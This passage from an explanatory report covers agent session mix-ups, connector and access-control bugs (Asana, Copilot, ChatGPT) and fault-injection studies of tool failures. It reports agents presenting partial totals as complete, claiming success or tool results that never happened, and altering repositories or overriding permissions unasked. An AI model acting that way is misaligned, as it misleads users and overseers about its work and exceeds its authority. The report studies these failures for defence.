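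A member of Cursor's staff ruled out a leak in the first reply, before canardleteer had supplied a conversation ID. When canardleteer asked, "How do you really know?", staff stood by the assessment and answered that models can produce very specific names and paths. Staff later opened a ticket, but canardleteer reported hearing nothing more about it.

canardleteer also went through the agent's tool calls one by one. The agent had not searched the web, and the first foreign path appeared in a request that the model wrote, before any tool had returned foreign material. This makes a faulty tool or search result unlikely. But it can't show whether the model invented the path or read it in text that a bug had placed in its context.

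canardleteer asked the model itself and got the reply that the details were oddly specific for an invention. That reply is very weak evidence that the details were real, because the model has no access to Cursor's records and the invented report on the Kazakh company was also specific.

Two other cases look more like text the model invented. In *Agent response corrupted*, a sentence in Italian about a WordPress project broke off and continued as code for a password-reset page. In *Foreign code in agent response*, a generic web-programming tutorial appeared in the middle of an answer. Staff checked both requests and found no other account involved. Password-reset pages and tutorials are common in public code, so a model can easily write one without seeing another user's session. The user who received the tutorial wasn't persuaded, and wrote that watching the answer change felt like "phone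 wiretapping".

All four users had left Cursor on its automatic setting, which chooses the model for them. In the first case, staff blamed a known issue with the model the setting had chosen. That may be right, but a fault in the servers running that model could produce the same pattern. Staff did not explain in these threads what made the model change subject.

Foreign text can also come from the user's own work in another window. In *Agent Context Isolation Seems to Break During Skill Usage*, a user asked Cursor's agent to review a code change and approved posting the review. The agent also replied in a Slack thread that the user had mentioned only in a different session. In *Content pollution between concurrent chats*, Cursor staff acknowledged a problem of this kind, told yaakov_fg they were working on better separation between chats, and recommended separate windows in the meantime.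 Such mix-ups don't involve another customer's data, but the agent can still send private text to the wrong people.

### Disputed reports about Claude and ChatGPT

On 5 June 2026, during an outage, several customers said that Claude's API had returned answers to other people's prompts. cside's *AI API security* (2026) mentions a widely shared case in which one person's task appeared in an unrelated user's response. TechRound quoted an AI specialist who posted that the API was "leaking customer data".

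Anthropic reported "elevated errors" on five models and said all had recovered within about three and a half hours. Its incident report did not mention exposure of customer data, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026). TechRound wrote that Anthropic was investigating the claim of a leak. That may be a misreading, because in the status updates copied in Pingoru's *Elevated errors on many Claude models* (2026), Anthropic said only that it was investigating the "issue", which was the outage. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied a leak at that point.

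cside, which sells security software for websites, considered the reports consistent with a leak and compared them with the Redis incident. They are also consistent with invention. If an overloaded system dropped or shortened some prompts, the model would have had little or nothing to answer, as in the transcription case, and customers would have received fluent replies to questions they had never asked. It would help a great deal if another customer recognised the prompt in one of the screenshots. But cside chose not to reproduce them, since they might contain a real customer's data.

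About a month later, a Claude Code user filed a GitHub bug report about a possible leak. The foreign text was about the game Minecraft. The user acknowledged that an earlier tool result had listed a file called minecraft.py, which belongs to a common package for colouring code, so the model may have picked up the subject there. Anthropic had not clarified what happened when Cosmic (2026) wrote about the report on 4 July.

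The same user then had a similar experience in Claude's phone app. Both times, the odd text was the first reply after a pause of more than five minutes, when the prompt cache had probably expired. This timing counts against the user's suspicion that the cache was the cause, because a stranger's stored data would be more likely to appear on a cache hit. It doesn't rule out a mix-up elsewhere, such as in the delivery of replies.

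The evidence about OpenAI's products is much weaker. In the online discussion of the Claude Code report, one person said Codex had produced a file of notes about a user that "looked awfully real" and had nothing to do with their work. The comment gave no request ID for OpenAI to trace, and the company did not reply in the discussion.

Real strangers' conversations did become visible later in July, but for a different reason. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude chats had turned up in Google's search results, some reportedly with names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Users had created links to the chats with Claude's share feature, and search engines had indexed the pages. Anthropic said the feature had worked as intended, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says your leaked Claude chats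 are working as intended*. An agent with web search could in principle find and quote such a page, so even a stranger's genuine conversation with an AI appearing in the agent's output doesn't prove that two sessions were mixed up.

### How to tell a leak from an invention

A user who sees foreign text should stop the agent and save the raw output, the time, the request ID and the log of tool calls. Searching their own recent sessions for the text may immediately explain where it came from. They shouldn't post the text on social media, because it may be somebody's private data. After that, four checks can help.

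| Check | Who can do it | Result that suggests a leak | Result that suggests an invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the request and search other customers' traffic for the text | The provider | Another session contains the text | No other session contains it |
| Plant random markers in separate accounts | The provider, or a customer with two accounts | A marker appears in the wrong account | None (a clean result proves little) |
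| Look up paths, names and figures | Anyone, for public facts | The details are correct but not public | The details are wrong |
| Run the model on empty or shortened input | Anyone with access to the model | None (a blank reply proves little) | The model writes similar text |

Request tracing can come closest to establishing whether the text came from another session or the model invented it, provided that the tracing covers the right systems. The product company has to check its session records, and the company running the model has to check which other requests shared the same server and memory at the time. The most useful step is to search for the suspect text in other customers' prompts and replies.

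That search is possible only while the text still exists. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' Claude Code data for 30 days, and some organisations have an agreement that it keeps none. Cursor's staff asked canardleteer to turn off privacy mode, if possible, and reproduce the problem, but that doesn't help if the event happens only once. Strict privacy settings therefore make a real leak harder to prove, although they also limit how much data the company holds.

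A planted marker can prove a leak beyond reasonable doubt, because a random string of 20 letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values, and a model that has never seen the string has essentially no chance of writing it. But if a mix-up affects one request in 100,000, a test with 10,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of catching it (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). The provider can test on a much larger scale than a customer can and keep the markers in place permanently.

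Looking up a path on the user's own machine tells us little, as the Cursor case showed. A better test is whether the details match something real elsewhere. A real company's name or a word-for-word match with public code isn't enough, because a model can reproduce either from its training data. Correct details that were never public would be strong evidence of a leak, but often only the provider can check them without sharing a stranger's data.

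Running the model repeatedly on empty input shows what it can invent. If it produces reports or file paths similar to those in the original session, invention is a good explanation for them, though not a proven one. The provider can run a better test by replaying the original request on the same software and checking whether the whole prompt reached the model.

The result matters for breach notification. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. Invented text does not trigger these duties because it exposes no one's data.

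Someone who sees another user's text usually can't tell whose it is, and the victim usually doesn't know about the leak, so the provider has to identify the victim. In 2023 OpenAI combined several data sources to identify the affected users. It told them their payment details might have been exposed, without waiting for proof that a stranger had seen them.

A business that uses an agent should immediately report any text that seems to come from another session to the provider. It should ask which records the provider searched, for what period, and whether they included the model servers. Those questions remain unanswered if someone at the provider says the model must have hallucinated but hasn't yet seen the request sent to the model. If the relevant records no longer exist, the business can't rule out a breach and should take legal advice on that basis.

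Proving that the model invented the foreign text settles only whether another user's data leaked. Another user in canardleteer's thread said that Cursor had started working on other people's projects and had changed the user's remote code repository without asking. Someone would have to find and undo those changes wherever the foreign text came from.

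## Connectors that return the wrong data or grant too much access

An agent can receive another customer's data if the service behind a connector returns records it should have withheld. This can happen even when every session stays separate, the user signs in properly, and the agent makes a sensible request. A connector can also let the agent do more than anyone intended.

### How a connector limits what an agent can see and do

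Suppose Maya, who works at the furniture shop, asks an agent which deliveries are late. The shop keeps its orders in an online service that thousands of other businesses also use.

The order service first has to identify the request as Maya's. Many connectors use OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise one program to act for them in another without sharing their password. Maya signs in to the order service and approves the agent, and the service issues an access token tied to her account. The company running the agent often stores that token with other users' tokens. Slides from the security conference Black Hat (2025) describe platforms that manage tool tokens for all their users. If the platform picks the wrong token, the order service will treat Maya's request as another user's, and the reply may look normal.

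A company can avoid separate sign-ins by giving the agent one shared account, but then anyone who can talk to the agent, even an intern, can read whatever that account can read. MCP now has a better way to reduce consent prompts. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an extension that lets an employer approve connectors centrally, so that staff have them from their first login. Each person still has their own identity, though a wrong central setting could affect the whole staff.

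The token also has scopes, which are the kinds of action it permits. Maya's might allow reading orders but not refunding them. Scopes can be too broad, as they were for a token at the software company PocketOS.

A missing permission is usually easier to notice than an excessive one, but a fallback can hide it. Saxton (2026), in *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing*, planned to compare a new search tool with an old one over two weeks. The new tool worked when Saxton called it directly, but nobody had added it to the list of tools the agents were allowed to use. Saxton discovered this on the first day by running a job as the scheduler would run it, when the system refused the agent permission. The agents' instructions told them to fall back on the old tool, so without that check Saxton would have spent two weeks comparing the old tool with itself.

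The service needs a tenant filter to limit whose orders Maya can read, because scopes don't do this. The filter is typically a condition in each database query, such as "find late orders where the tenant is shop 17". If a programmer forgets the condition in one query, the search returns late orders from every shop. Maya's identity, token and scope are all correct, so nothing raises an error.

Finally, the model chooses a tool by reading its name and description. If a tool described as "search orders" covers only archived orders, the agent may miss current orders that are late and tell Maya that nothing is late.

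Developers can also give each agent its own list of tools, but this doesn't necessarily protect the data. *Copilot Studio* (Gomez, 2026) describes a demonstration built on Microsoft's platform for making agents, with separate agents for sales, finance and inventory. All three used one server with eight tools, and the platform let each agent call only the tools assigned to it. The finance agent could not look up stock, even if its model tried to. But the server did not check tokens or identities, and Gomez's setup notes included opening it to anonymous visitors, so anyone with the address could have used all eight tools.

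Gomez proposes enforcing access on the server, for each table and field. This matters even more with general-purpose tools. If a single "read records" tool replaces separate tools for credit and stock data, a list of allowed tools can no longer permit access to one and block access to the other.

### The Asana exposure

Asana makes software for managing projects and tasks. On 1 May 2025 it released an MCP server so that customers could use AI tools with their Asana data. On 4 June it found that the server could expose one organisation's data to users in another, and took the server offline.

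Asana told customers that a bug could have exposed some of their information, including projects, teams and tasks, to other users of its MCP server, according to the security company UpGuard (2025). Any exposure would have been limited by the MCP user's own permissions. Asana said that the bug was in its own code and that nobody had hacked its systems. UpGuard reported no indication that any user had viewed another organisation's data.

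TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the bug affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 customers, citing what Asana told the news site BleepingComputer. Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server, so the 1,000 are probably organisations whose data might have been exposed. The number whose data reached a stranger could be much smaller.

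According to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), Asana's public status page listed the server as "undergoing maintenance" on 5 June and did not mention a bug until 16 June, the day Asana notified customers. Service returned on 17 June, but customers had to reconnect by hand because Asana had reset all connections.

Asana did not explain in its notice what was wrong with the code. A commentator at SANS, a security training organisation, wrote that incomplete access checks had let users reach the types of data they were allowed to see, but from other customers. If so, the scopes limiting the types of data worked, but the tenant filter that should have kept customers' data separate failed. This explanation fits Asana's description, but it is an outsider's interpretation.

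Adversa AI, a security vendor, says the server reused cached results without rechecking which organisation was asking, kept connections open too long and had never been tested with several organisations at once. It gives no source for these details. A cache could cause such a leak, because returning a stored result skips the database query that filters by organisation. But a query that never had the filter would leak data in the same way, and Asana hasn't said publicly which happened.

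### What a model adds when a tenant filter fails

An agent could make such a leak worse in several ways. These are inferences, because Asana's notice does not describe what any agent did with another organisation's records.

An agent searches more widely than most people do. If a user asks why the spring launch is late, the agent might run 40 searches for words such as "launch", "delay" and "supplier". If each search had an independent 2% chance of returning a foreign record, the agent would have a 55% chance of retrieving at least one (1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55). A user who opened their own project page and read the latest update might never see a foreign record.

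The model then combines the results. Suppose one of them is a brewery's task about moving its launch to June because of a bottle recall. In Asana's own interface, a user at the furniture shop would probably notice the mistake from the brewery's project name and staff names. The agent might report only that "the launch has moved to June because of a supplier problem", which is plausible for a furniture shop.

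Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. That would be hard for a customer who had only an agent's summary with no links to the original records. They would have to recover the agent's tool results, if anyone had kept them.

Repairing the filter doesn't remove copies the agent has already made. If the agent saves its summary as a new task in the shop's account, Asana stores it as the shop's own data, and a working tenant filter will keep returning it. The agent might also pass the information to another service. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* describes how data can leak from one connected tool to another during a single research task.

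A model could also limit the damage if it recognized that a furniture shop has no reason to recall bottles and checked with the user. But this is a poor substitute for a tenant filter, because by then the model has already received another tenant's data.

### Confidential email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft's Copilot Chat answers questions about a user's work by searching their email and files. An organisation can mark a message with a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from using messages with that label.

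Without the policy, the label may not stop Copilot from using the content. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, labelled content that Copilot must ignore in certain Office programs can still be available to it elsewhere, including in Copilot Chat. A label is only information attached to the message, so each piece of software that retrieves the message has to check the label and apply the policy.

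In early 2026 one of those checks failed. According to Windows Central, Microsoft acknowledged in a notice dated 3 February (CW1226324) that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails even where a policy was in place. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

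Office365ITPros also tested the policy after the fix by sending a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The search could still find the message, but the policy check kept its contents out of the answer. During the fault, the check failed to block messages in the two folders. The model had no separate way to enforce the policy, and it summarised the text it received.

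Microsoft told The Stack, a technology news site, that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". The first claim is plausible, because users were asking about their own mailboxes. The second is true only in a narrow sense. The organisations' policy settings may not have changed, but Copilot didn't follow them for those two folders, even though the policy existed to keep such messages away from Copilot.

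Microsoft also described the emails as ones the user had written. But a sent reply often includes the message it answers, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* suggests Copilot could probably read whole threads, including incoming mail.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft logged it on 3 February and within three hours had identified the cause and begun deploying a fix, but the fix was still reaching some customers on 19 February. TechInformed pointed out that Microsoft's public notices did not disclose when the defect began or how many organisations and emails it affected. It is surprising that the fault reached customers, since Sent Items is an obvious folder to test.

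### A follow-up call through the wrong connector

On 5 November 2026 a developer reported in *Security*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that ChatGPT had started a task through one connector and continued it through another (AldiPower, 2026). According to the post, the account had two connectors to the same MCP server, a custom one for development and the published version of the app. Each had its own OAuth registration, so the server treated them as two different clients acting for one user.

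The developer asked for an action that needed the user's confirmation. The first connector displayed a widget (a small interactive panel inside the chat) that supplied a one-time confirmation code. ChatGPT then sent the code in a follow-up call through the second connector, without telling the user that it had switched connectors.

This is a single report, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has replied. The code went back to the same server, and the post reports no harm. A similar switch could matter if one connector led to a test system and the other to real customer accounts, or if the two belonged to different companies.

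The cause could be in the model or in ChatGPT's software. OpenAI's guide to developer mode advises users to say which app they prefer when several overlap, so the choice of app depends at least partly on the model. With two nearly identical sets of tools, the model may have picked the wrong one.

Other reports on the forum also suggest a software fault, though their symptoms differ. *Widget follow-up prompts fail to trigger connector tools* (2026) describes widget messages that reached the model without any of the connector's tools attached. In *Built-in Apps disappear after invoking a custom MCP connector in the same ChatGPT conversation*, a user called a custom connector and other apps then vanished from the chat. If the first connector's tools had similarly vanished from AldiPower's conversation, the model would have had only the second connector's tools to call.

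OpenAI could determine whether the model or the software caused the error by checking which connector the model named in its request. If the model named the first connector and the software called the second, this was an ordinary bug. Whatever the cause, a server can be protected by having it accept a confirmation code only from the client that started the task.

### Connectors that change after approval

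An organisation may check a connector's tools and permissions and approve it, and the company that runs it may later add more. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors already available in the two products and found that 931 (37%) changed in some way. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, so it has an interest in making them look alarming.

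The 37% includes any change to a connector's tools, descriptions, permissions or other features. PromptArmor counted 1,686 new tools and 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions, but only 86 new OAuth scopes. Even if each scope belonged to a different connector, only 86 connectors, or about 3%, would have requested wider permissions. The true share is probably lower, since Slack, Brex and Dropbox appear to account for 57 of the 86 scopes. Another 21 connectors that could previously only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it.

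Some of the individual changes were large.

| Connector | Tools at start | Tools at end | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 14 | 32 | Scopes rose from 1 to 34 |
| Dropbox | 8 | 24 | Tools that can write rose from 3 to 10, scopes from 0 to 8 |
| Miro | 5 | 31 | Tools that can write rose from 1 to 15 |
| Google Drive | 35 | 47 | Tools marked destructive rose from 9 to 16 |

Adding a tool to a connector does not automatically expand the permissions of the user's token. If Maya's token is read-only, a new delete tool should fail until she approves a wider scope. But a connector with only read tools may hold a token that already permits writing, in which case the delete tool could work immediately.

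Connectors can also change how the agent behaves by adding instructions to its context, and 283 of them began to do so during the study. One of these, Aleph, added an instruction to submit feedback whenever a tool gave wrong or incomplete results. PromptArmor warns that this feedback could contain sensitive data from the user's work.

### Which of these were compound failures

The Asana exposure was mainly an ordinary bug. A conventional program connected to the server could presumably have received the same records, much as the 2023 Redis bug exposed data with no model involved. An agent that searches widely isn't making a model error, even if it retrieves more of other organizations' data. The exposure could still have led to a compound failure if an agent saw the brewery's name on a record and reported the contents as the furniture shop's own, but no such case is publicly known.

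The Copilot fault was also mainly an ordinary bug. A competent assistant given a user's email and asked to summarise it would have done so. Correcting the policy check fixed the problem without changing the model.

Gomez's open server was a configuration mistake, and a stranger could use it without any model error. Saxton's missing permission was also a configuration mistake, since the agents followed their instructions exactly.

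The ChatGPT misrouting has not been classified as a software bug or a model error. It would be a bug if the software changed the destination, and a model error if the model chose the wrong connector from a correct list. If the right connector was missing from the list and the model used the wrong one without telling the user, both would have contributed.

Most of the changes PromptArmor recorded were probably deliberate rather than bugs, and the study doesn't link any of them to an accident. A compound failure could occur if an organisation's software failed to block a newly added tool, and an agent asked to tidy a shared folder then used that tool to delete files people still needed.

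## What models do when a tool returns wrong or partial data

Companies that disclose a connector fault, as Asana did, rarely say what agents did with the bad data. Researchers can study this through fault injection, in which they give an agent a task with a known answer, deliberately break one of its tools, and compare the agent's answer with the correct one.

### Four agents and nine faults

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested agents on 30 tasks using real files, databases and a small web server. The minimum number of tool calls ranged from two to seven, depending on the task. In runs with a fault, the fault occurred the first time the agent made a particular call. Some faults, such as timeouts, went away half the time when the agent retried. Others, such as denied permission, never went away, but every task had another route to the answer.

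The researchers planned a fault in 2,100 runs. They graded each answer as correct, as an honest failure if the agent said the data was unavailable or gave no result, or as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact.

| Model | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
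| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |

Claude Haiku found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, a difference that a buyer comparing only their success rates would miss.

The results also varied with the kind of fault.

| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
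| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Authorisation required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program ends with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data led to far more fabrication than any other fault. The kind of fault accounted for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the fault matters more than the model, but most of the variation came from something else, such as the task or chance.

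Agents rarely recovered when they were denied permission, partly because the experiment stopped them from changing file permissions. When the researchers allowed such changes, DeepSeek's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing permissions counts as recovery in a test environment, but in a company the agent might be overriding a restriction that somebody set on purpose.

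The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the effect of partial data. In 17 of the 324 partial-data runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84, the fault changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row and so had none to lose. If none of those 101 runs ended in fabrication, the rate in the other 223 was about 56%. But the paper gives no fabrication rate for runs without a fault, and these agents would presumably have got some tasks wrong anyway.

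### Silent ingestion

In one run, the agent had to add up revenue from a table, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added those rows correctly but reported the result as "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750, so the reported figure left out about a third of the revenue.

The agent added real figures correctly but wrongly said that it had covered all the rows. "Fabrication" in this study therefore includes totals that the model computed from incomplete data but presented as complete, as well as figures that it made up.

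The researchers attribute such errors to silent ingestion. Their data don't fit the other explanation they considered, that agents keep retrying a broken tool and finally invent something under pressure. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%, while those that repeated it once or not at all fabricated in 20.7%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the second group seems to include the partial-data runs, where the agent saw no error and had no failing call to repeat.

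In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The agent repeated the call more than once in only 55 runs, too few to show whether the extra retries helped.

The best evidence comes from a test that changed only the content the tool returned, and not the tasks, the broken call or how long the fault lasted.

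| What the tool returned | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial result | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Explicit denial | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Replacing partial data with a denial cut fabrication by 19 percentage points. Correct answers rose by almost as much, and honest failures hardly changed. Apparently, agents that received a denial looked for the other route to the answer, which they had no reason to do when they believed they already had the data. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek's fabrication rate fell from 25% to zero, while the smaller Llama model's fell only from 37% to 33%.

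These fabrications are compound failures only when the agent had evidence in its context that rows were missing. Without such evidence, a careful person would also have reported $32,000, and the bug alone caused the error. If an earlier result had shown that the table had twice as many rows, the agent should have noticed the discrepancy. The study does not separate these cases, so its 38.3% is not a rate of compound failure.

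*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a published account of a working product in which a tool returned a stored web error page and the agent turned it into a confident analysis. A competent person would have seen that the error page wasn't the data. People reading the output were the first to notice 70% of that system's silent failures.

### How often agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested whether agents react to a bad tool result at all. It used six models and 24 tasks in simulated settings, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel service, for a total of 1,920 trials. Each fault occurred only once, and later calls worked normally. Another language model, which wasn't told whether a fault had occurred, read the tool's result and the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

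Agents did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error. The rate was nearly identical for a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, although each requires a different response. The rate was 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible but wrong value.

Agents reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, but also in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked properly. Suppose there are 1,000 trials with a wrong value, and in 268 of them the agent would have reported a problem whatever the tool returned. The agent reported a problem in 588 trials, so the wrong value prompted 320 reports in the remaining 732 trials, or 44%. The same calculation gives 88% for explicit errors. This assumes that a fault doesn't change how often agents report problems for unrelated reasons.

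The baseline also shows why a product can't stop whenever an agent says something looks wrong. If five calls in 1,000 return a wrong value, these rates imply that the agent would make about three justified complaints and 267 false ones.

Wrong values had little effect on the final state of the simulated accounts and files. After a wrong value, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time, so the difference is within ordinary variation. In these tasks, a wrong value that the agent only read could mislead the user without changing any records. A wrong value would do more harm if an agent used it to decide which accounts to delete.

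### Whether more reasoning helps

The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps models handle tool faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* paired reasoning models, which deliberate at length before answering, with models from the same family that don't. Over 450 matched pairs, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered no more often. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, removing the agents' written reasoning, or chain of thought, raised the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 25.6%. With partial data, the rate rose from 38% to 52%.

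However, the two experiments changed different things. One stopped the agent from writing notes before each action, so it had nowhere to write that a result looked incomplete. The other let both sibling models write such notes and instructed every model to work step by step, so it measured the effect of adding a long deliberation to ordinary step-by-step work. A few written notes could help a great deal even if further deliberation added nothing.

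They also measured different outcomes. Fabrication depends on whether the final answer is true, whereas noticing depended on what the agent said just after the fault. A reasoning model might spot a wrong value and try something else without mentioning it, which would count as not noticing. That would fit the reasoning models' more frequent changes of action, but these models didn't recover more often, so any unspoken noticing can't have helped much.

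The 9.3-point difference also combines loud and quiet failures, and it varied across model families. The gap was 16.6 points for Qwen and 6.2 for Claude, but the Claude result disappeared under a different statistical model. The gap for DeepSeek was 4.0 points, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek's reasoning model also sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

So the evidence is consistent. It seems unwise to make an agent act without writing down its reasoning, but a customer shouldn't expect a reasoning model to catch bad data just because it thinks for longer. Panthi and Abdelfattah's results also suggest this, since agents with a larger reasoning budget still benefited from an outside signal that a result was suspect, along with a list of other tools to try.

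### Why telling an agent to be careful often fails

Adding a warning to the agent's instructions made little difference in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, which tested this with one pair of Claude models. The warning told them to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed 59.6% of quiet failures with the warning and 60.6% without it.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested an instruction telling agents to report when data was unavailable and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the tool denied permission, but went from 38% to 40% when the tool returned partial data. The instruction helps only when an agent already treats its data as suspect, and an agent that adds up the rows it received doesn't recognize the total as an invented value.

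Some faults can't be detected from the result itself. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many records in a catalogue matched two or three conditions. In one fault, the catalogue ignored a condition and returned a normal-looking number, and it returned the same number if the agent asked again. Across several such faults, seven openly available models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. A checklist for inspecting results lowered this only to 72.3%, and a prompt that allowed the agent to say it couldn't determine the count lowered it only to 73.3%.

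Extra queries can expose the bug. Suppose the furniture shop's catalogue has 120 lamps, 30 of them red, and the search ignores colour. It returns 120 for red lamps and 120 for lamps that aren't red. The two counts should add up to 120, the total number of lamps, but they add up to 240. Few people would run that check on every search, so under the counterfactual test the wrong count counts mainly as a catalogue error.

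But many agents reported the number even after the software had run this check for them and warned that the result had failed. Wrong answers fell only to 70.1%. The agents' stated confidence dropped from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. After such a warning, giving the number without qualification is a model error. When the prompt also let the agents say they couldn't determine the count, wrong answers fell to 18.2% on average, ranging from zero to 59% across models.

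Instructions work much better when bad data is recognizably bad and the agent has an acceptable alternative to answering. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for information such as a bank account balance, but had the tool return nothing usable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value the tool had not supplied or blamed a policy or limitation that did not exist. With typical instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success with a "redacted" marker in place of the value.

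The researchers then required the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. They listed what counted as a failure, including empty, redacted and unreadable results. Across all the faults, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. When the model was told to verify the result but was given no way to declare failure, they fell only to 6.5%.

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that six models falsely reported success in 22.8% of cases after a tool failed. Instructing the models to be transparent reduced the rate to 9.3%, and a structured "evidence contract" reduced it to 0.8%.

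*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on quiet faults, where the tool often returned data that made no sense, such as contradictions, missing fields or physically impossible values. In some runs, a warning told the agent to consider whether the data was coherent, and to stop and report the problem if it couldn't work around it. When the fault affected only the first call, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. Both rates were still far below the 70% or more that these models achieved when the tools worked. Even with the warning, the nine models' recovery rate was on average 37 percentage points lower for quiet faults than for explicit errors.

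These instructions don't help when a shortened list looks complete. A model can truthfully write "OK" above the wrong revenue figure because it received readable rows. A monitoring program tested in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also helped least with partial data.

### Altered requests and tools that never ran

A bug can also corrupt the agent's request. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) let an agent write its first tool call, then changed one argument before the call ran. For example, a request for London's weather might become a request for Manchester's. The tool worked correctly but returned the result for the altered call.

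Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs in which the same model did the same task with and without an altered argument in a tool call. The altered argument raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. Many of the models already had trouble making valid tool calls, which hid some of the effect. Where the altered call ran and no call failed validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice that the result didn't match its request and repeat the call. In 286 pairs the change turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and in 157 of those the agent never made the call with the right argument.

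The study also measured how often agents reported results from tools that had not run. This happened in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The harness was largely responsible, because models often wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text, and the harness accepted the answer and dropped the request. Among the commercial models, this explains 462 of the 469 runs with no tool call. One Qwen model called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface.

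These are compound failures in a broad sense, because the model wrote a result it had never received and the harness passed it on. Fixing either fault would have prevented the false answer. But the harness was following its own rule, so the harness's fault was arguably poor design rather than a bug.

A model that never calls its tools can also look reliable in such tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to resist altered arguments, but it made no tool call in 165 of 175 runs, so there was usually nothing to alter. It scored 63.4% when a program only looked for words from the reference text in its answers, and 5.6% when Gurram checked the tool calls and values. Gurram has withdrawn several claims from the April 2026 version of the paper, including an estimate that an error had about a 62% chance of propagating, after finding that its scoring did not measure what it was supposed to. The paper also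 cites SSCBench, a benchmark that examines what fault-injection tests can prove.

### What a 0.5% fault rate could mean

As with Anthropic's misrouted requests, a small fault rate adds up over many calls. Suppose each tool call has a 0.5% chance of returning partial data and a task takes 20 calls. The chance that at least one call is faulty is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%.

If tool calls return partial data in 9.5% of tasks, and 38.3% of those tasks end in fabrication, a business that ran 10,000 tasks would get about 365 confident false answers. If the same calls returned an explicit authorisation error instead, the fabrication rate would be 13.2%, and the business would get about 126.

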